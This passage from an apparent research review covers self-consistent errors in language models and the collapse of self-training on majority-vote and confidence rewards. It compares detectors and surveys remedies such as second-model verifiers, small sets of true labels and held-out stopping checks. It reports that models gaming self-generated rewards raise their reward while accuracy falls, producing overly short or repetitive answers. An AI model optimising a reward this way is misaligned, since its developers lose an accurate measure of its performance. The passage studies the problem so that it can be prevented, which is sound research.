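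Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on science and trivia questions, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So self-consistent errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger, which is a problem for detectors that rely on inconsistency.

In tests on four models, semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around or below chance. It can do worse than chance because a wrong answer that never varies gets the best possible score, while some correct answers vary a little. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. Probes on the model's activations reached 0.75 to 0.86 on the dataset they were trained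 on.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, also found that detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that medical models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores. This correlation between models does not show that making a model more consistent causes such mistakes, and consistency across prompts differs from repetition across samples.

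### Collapse under self-generated rewards

The clearest evidence on repeated rounds of self-training comes from mathematics. The model solves each problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the solutions that reach the majority answer. The majority answer is recalculated after each update, so the labels change as the model changes.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers tuned the temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for moving away from the reference model, but nearly every setting eventually failed. With the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the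 data.

Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed, in different ways. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities made the answers too short, because every extra token lowers the product. Two rewards for low uncertainty led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

To see how training affected individual answers, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the low-uncertainty rewards. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer, much as in the worked example.

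Wang, Lu and colleagues (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones masked so that those had no effect on training. Accuracy rose and then fell rapidly with unmasked majority answers, but stayed stable when the wrong ones were masked. The share of correct majority answers also declined before the sharp fall in accuracy, as it would if training on errors produced more errors. Masking can help diagnose the problem but can't serve as a remedy, because it requires knowing which labels are wrong.

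Self-training is more likely to start reinforcing a model's errors on hard problems. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of problems where the model's majority answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty. This suggests a greater risk for a method that selects questions the model finds hard.

Wrong labels do not always spoil training. He et al. found no collapse within 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but consistently found it with 512 or more. In an extreme case, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on two sets of competition problems. They suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally, even if the model learns the wrong answers perfectly.

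*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers another explanation. All training examples adjust the same weights, and at practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels do damage only to the extent that they push the weights in the same direction. In five models, the pushes from wrong majority votes were as unrelated to one another as those from random rewards, so training on majority answers moved a model in nearly the same direction as training on true answers at each point examined. Models trained on true answers still ended up more accurate, and the masking experiment suggests that the errors eventually add up.

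None of these experiments tests factual recall, which differs from mathematics in relevant ways. Mathematics problems share methods, so practice on one can help with another even if its label is wrong, whereas learning when one observatory opened does little to help a model recall when another did. Factual errors may also be more systematic than mathematical ones. If a model guesses the most common birthplace whenever it is unsure, its wrong labels will all favour that place. However, Yeo's labels stay fixed throughout DPO, so they cannot get worse as the model changes. These studies therefore show that the loop exists, but not how quickly it would develop in a model trained on facts.

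### Remedies and the failures they address

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Outside information needed |
|---|---|---|
| documents | the model's usual answer is wrong | a correct passage for each question |
| a second model as verifier | one model repeats an error that others do not make | a model with different errors |
| a few true labels | wrong pseudo-labels mislead training | correct answers to some questions |
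| agreement across rounds | labels fluctuate during training | none |
| checks on explicit knowledge | an answer rests on a claim the model would reject if it checked | none |
| stopping on measured correctness | accuracy falls while consistency rises | correct answers to a separate test set |

Documents can correct an error even when the model repeats it in every answer it samples without them, and most of the gain in Yeo's experiment depended on them. They also make checking an answer easier than producing one, because the model only has to read a passage. If it checks a date from memory, it must recall the same fact again. In mathematics, a program can often check a solution that is hard to find, and He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from such checks than in a model's confidence.

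**A second model** helps detect errors if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They had a verifier model read the first model's answers, trained a probe on the verifier's activations, and combined its score with the score from a probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A larger verifier from a different model family worked best in their comparison, but even a 3-billion-parameter verifier improved the detection of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors.

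A simpler option is to have several models vote, as in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), so that the others can outvote a model that is consistently wrong. Voting fails when the models share an error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

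The 87% and the 9.6% aren't directly comparable, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, often including one written to be tempting, while an open question allows many. Tan's figure also counts only errors that the second model repeats in every sample. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. A stronger verifier will make fewer errors, but its errors are more likely to match those of another strong model.

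Ferdinan and colleagues propose that one model could teach another whenever the first answers consistently and the second does not. The second model would then also learn any errors the first makes consistently, so the first model's answers need to be checked for correctness as well as consistency.

**A few true labels** help much more if training also removes bad pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on features such as the spread of a model's answers, their length and the model's internal activations. The first classifier picks out the majority answers most likely to be correct, and the model trains on those. The second selects, from the remaining questions, those where a wrong label would mislead training most. These get true labels, and the model skips the others. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

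| Model | Untrained | No true labels | 20% at random | 20% selected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference when the rest kept their majority answers as pseudo-labels. Models trained on the labelled fifth alone did better than models trained on all the questions, so the bad pseudo-labels hurt more than the good ones helped. When the questions to label were selected instead of drawn at random, the models closed 55% to 88% of the gap between having no true labels and having all of them.

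For the smallest model, leaving out unreliable pseudo-labels seems to have mattered more than choosing the best questions to label. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues used the true answers to pick the most misleading fifth of the questions for labelling, but kept the majority answers to all the others as pseudo-labels. The smallest model scored only 22.8%, no better than with random labels.

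Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report even better results with fewer labels in *DE-Venus*, where some training setups with true answers for 10% of the problems outperformed training with true answers for all of them. One method they include tracks how often the model reaches its majority answer during training, and keeps an unlabelled problem only if this frequency changes in the same way as it does on labelled problems.

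A developer could also leave out pseudo-labels when agreement is weak, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) recommends. Otherwise GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, gives the most weight to samples that match the least certain labels. It scales each reward by how much the rewards for that question vary. If a share f of the samples gives the majority answer, each of those samples gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), which is about 0.33 when 90% of the samples agree and 1.53 when only 30% do.

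This remedy doesn't suit self-training on unknown data, which would have little left to train on without the questions on which agreement is weak.

**Agreement across rounds** steadies labels that would otherwise change with each vote. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two answers people would prefer. They counted a vote for one answer as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, then added the average of the current votes to the average of the labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the sum became the new label, and the model skipped the pair if the sum was zero.

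On five sets of preference judgements, plain majority voting averaged 69.5% with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 71.7% with the 8-billion version. Agreement across rounds alone averaged 70.3% and 72.2%, less than a point higher in each case. The full method, which also rewards explanations that resemble one another, averaged 71.0% and 73.5%.

Under this formula, the remedy also cannot easily correct an early mistake. If every earlier label favoured the wrong answer, their average is −1. The current votes can average at most +1, so even a unanimous vote for the right answer only brings the sum to zero. The method protects against labels that drift, but in the observatory example it would help preserve the wrong answer, 1928. Preference judgements are also a different task from factual recall, so the gain may not be the same size for factual recall.

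Checks on explicit knowledge have the model write down the facts it is relying on and verify them before using them. *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs* uses these checks to choose which self-written examples to train on. Average performance on six benchmarks rose from 52.79% to 56.54% over several rounds. The checks should catch an answer that contradicts something the model knows, but they will not catch a false belief that the model also accepts when it checks, because the same model writes the facts and judges them.

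*CoVerRL* (2026) trains a model to answer and verify at the same time, so that each skill can improve the other. It aims to escape what it calls the consensus trap, in which a model's answers become less varied and the model grows overconfident in systematic errors. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that refinements to majority voting reduce the problem but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

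**Stopping training based on measured correctness** limits the damage when the other remedies fail. The reward cannot show when to stop, since it kept rising as accuracy fell. He et al. propose a measure of how long a model can train before it collapses, and present it as needing no known correct answers. But they define collapse by how often the self-generated rewards match the true ones, so detecting it under that definition requires known correct answers.

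For factual self-training, a developer could set aside a few hundred questions with verified answers and test the model on them at regular intervals. Even 200 questions would reveal a collapse in accuracy, but not a slow decline of one or two percentage points. The set should include both questions the detector flagged and questions it classed as known, because an error the model made consistently from the start will appear only among those classed as known.
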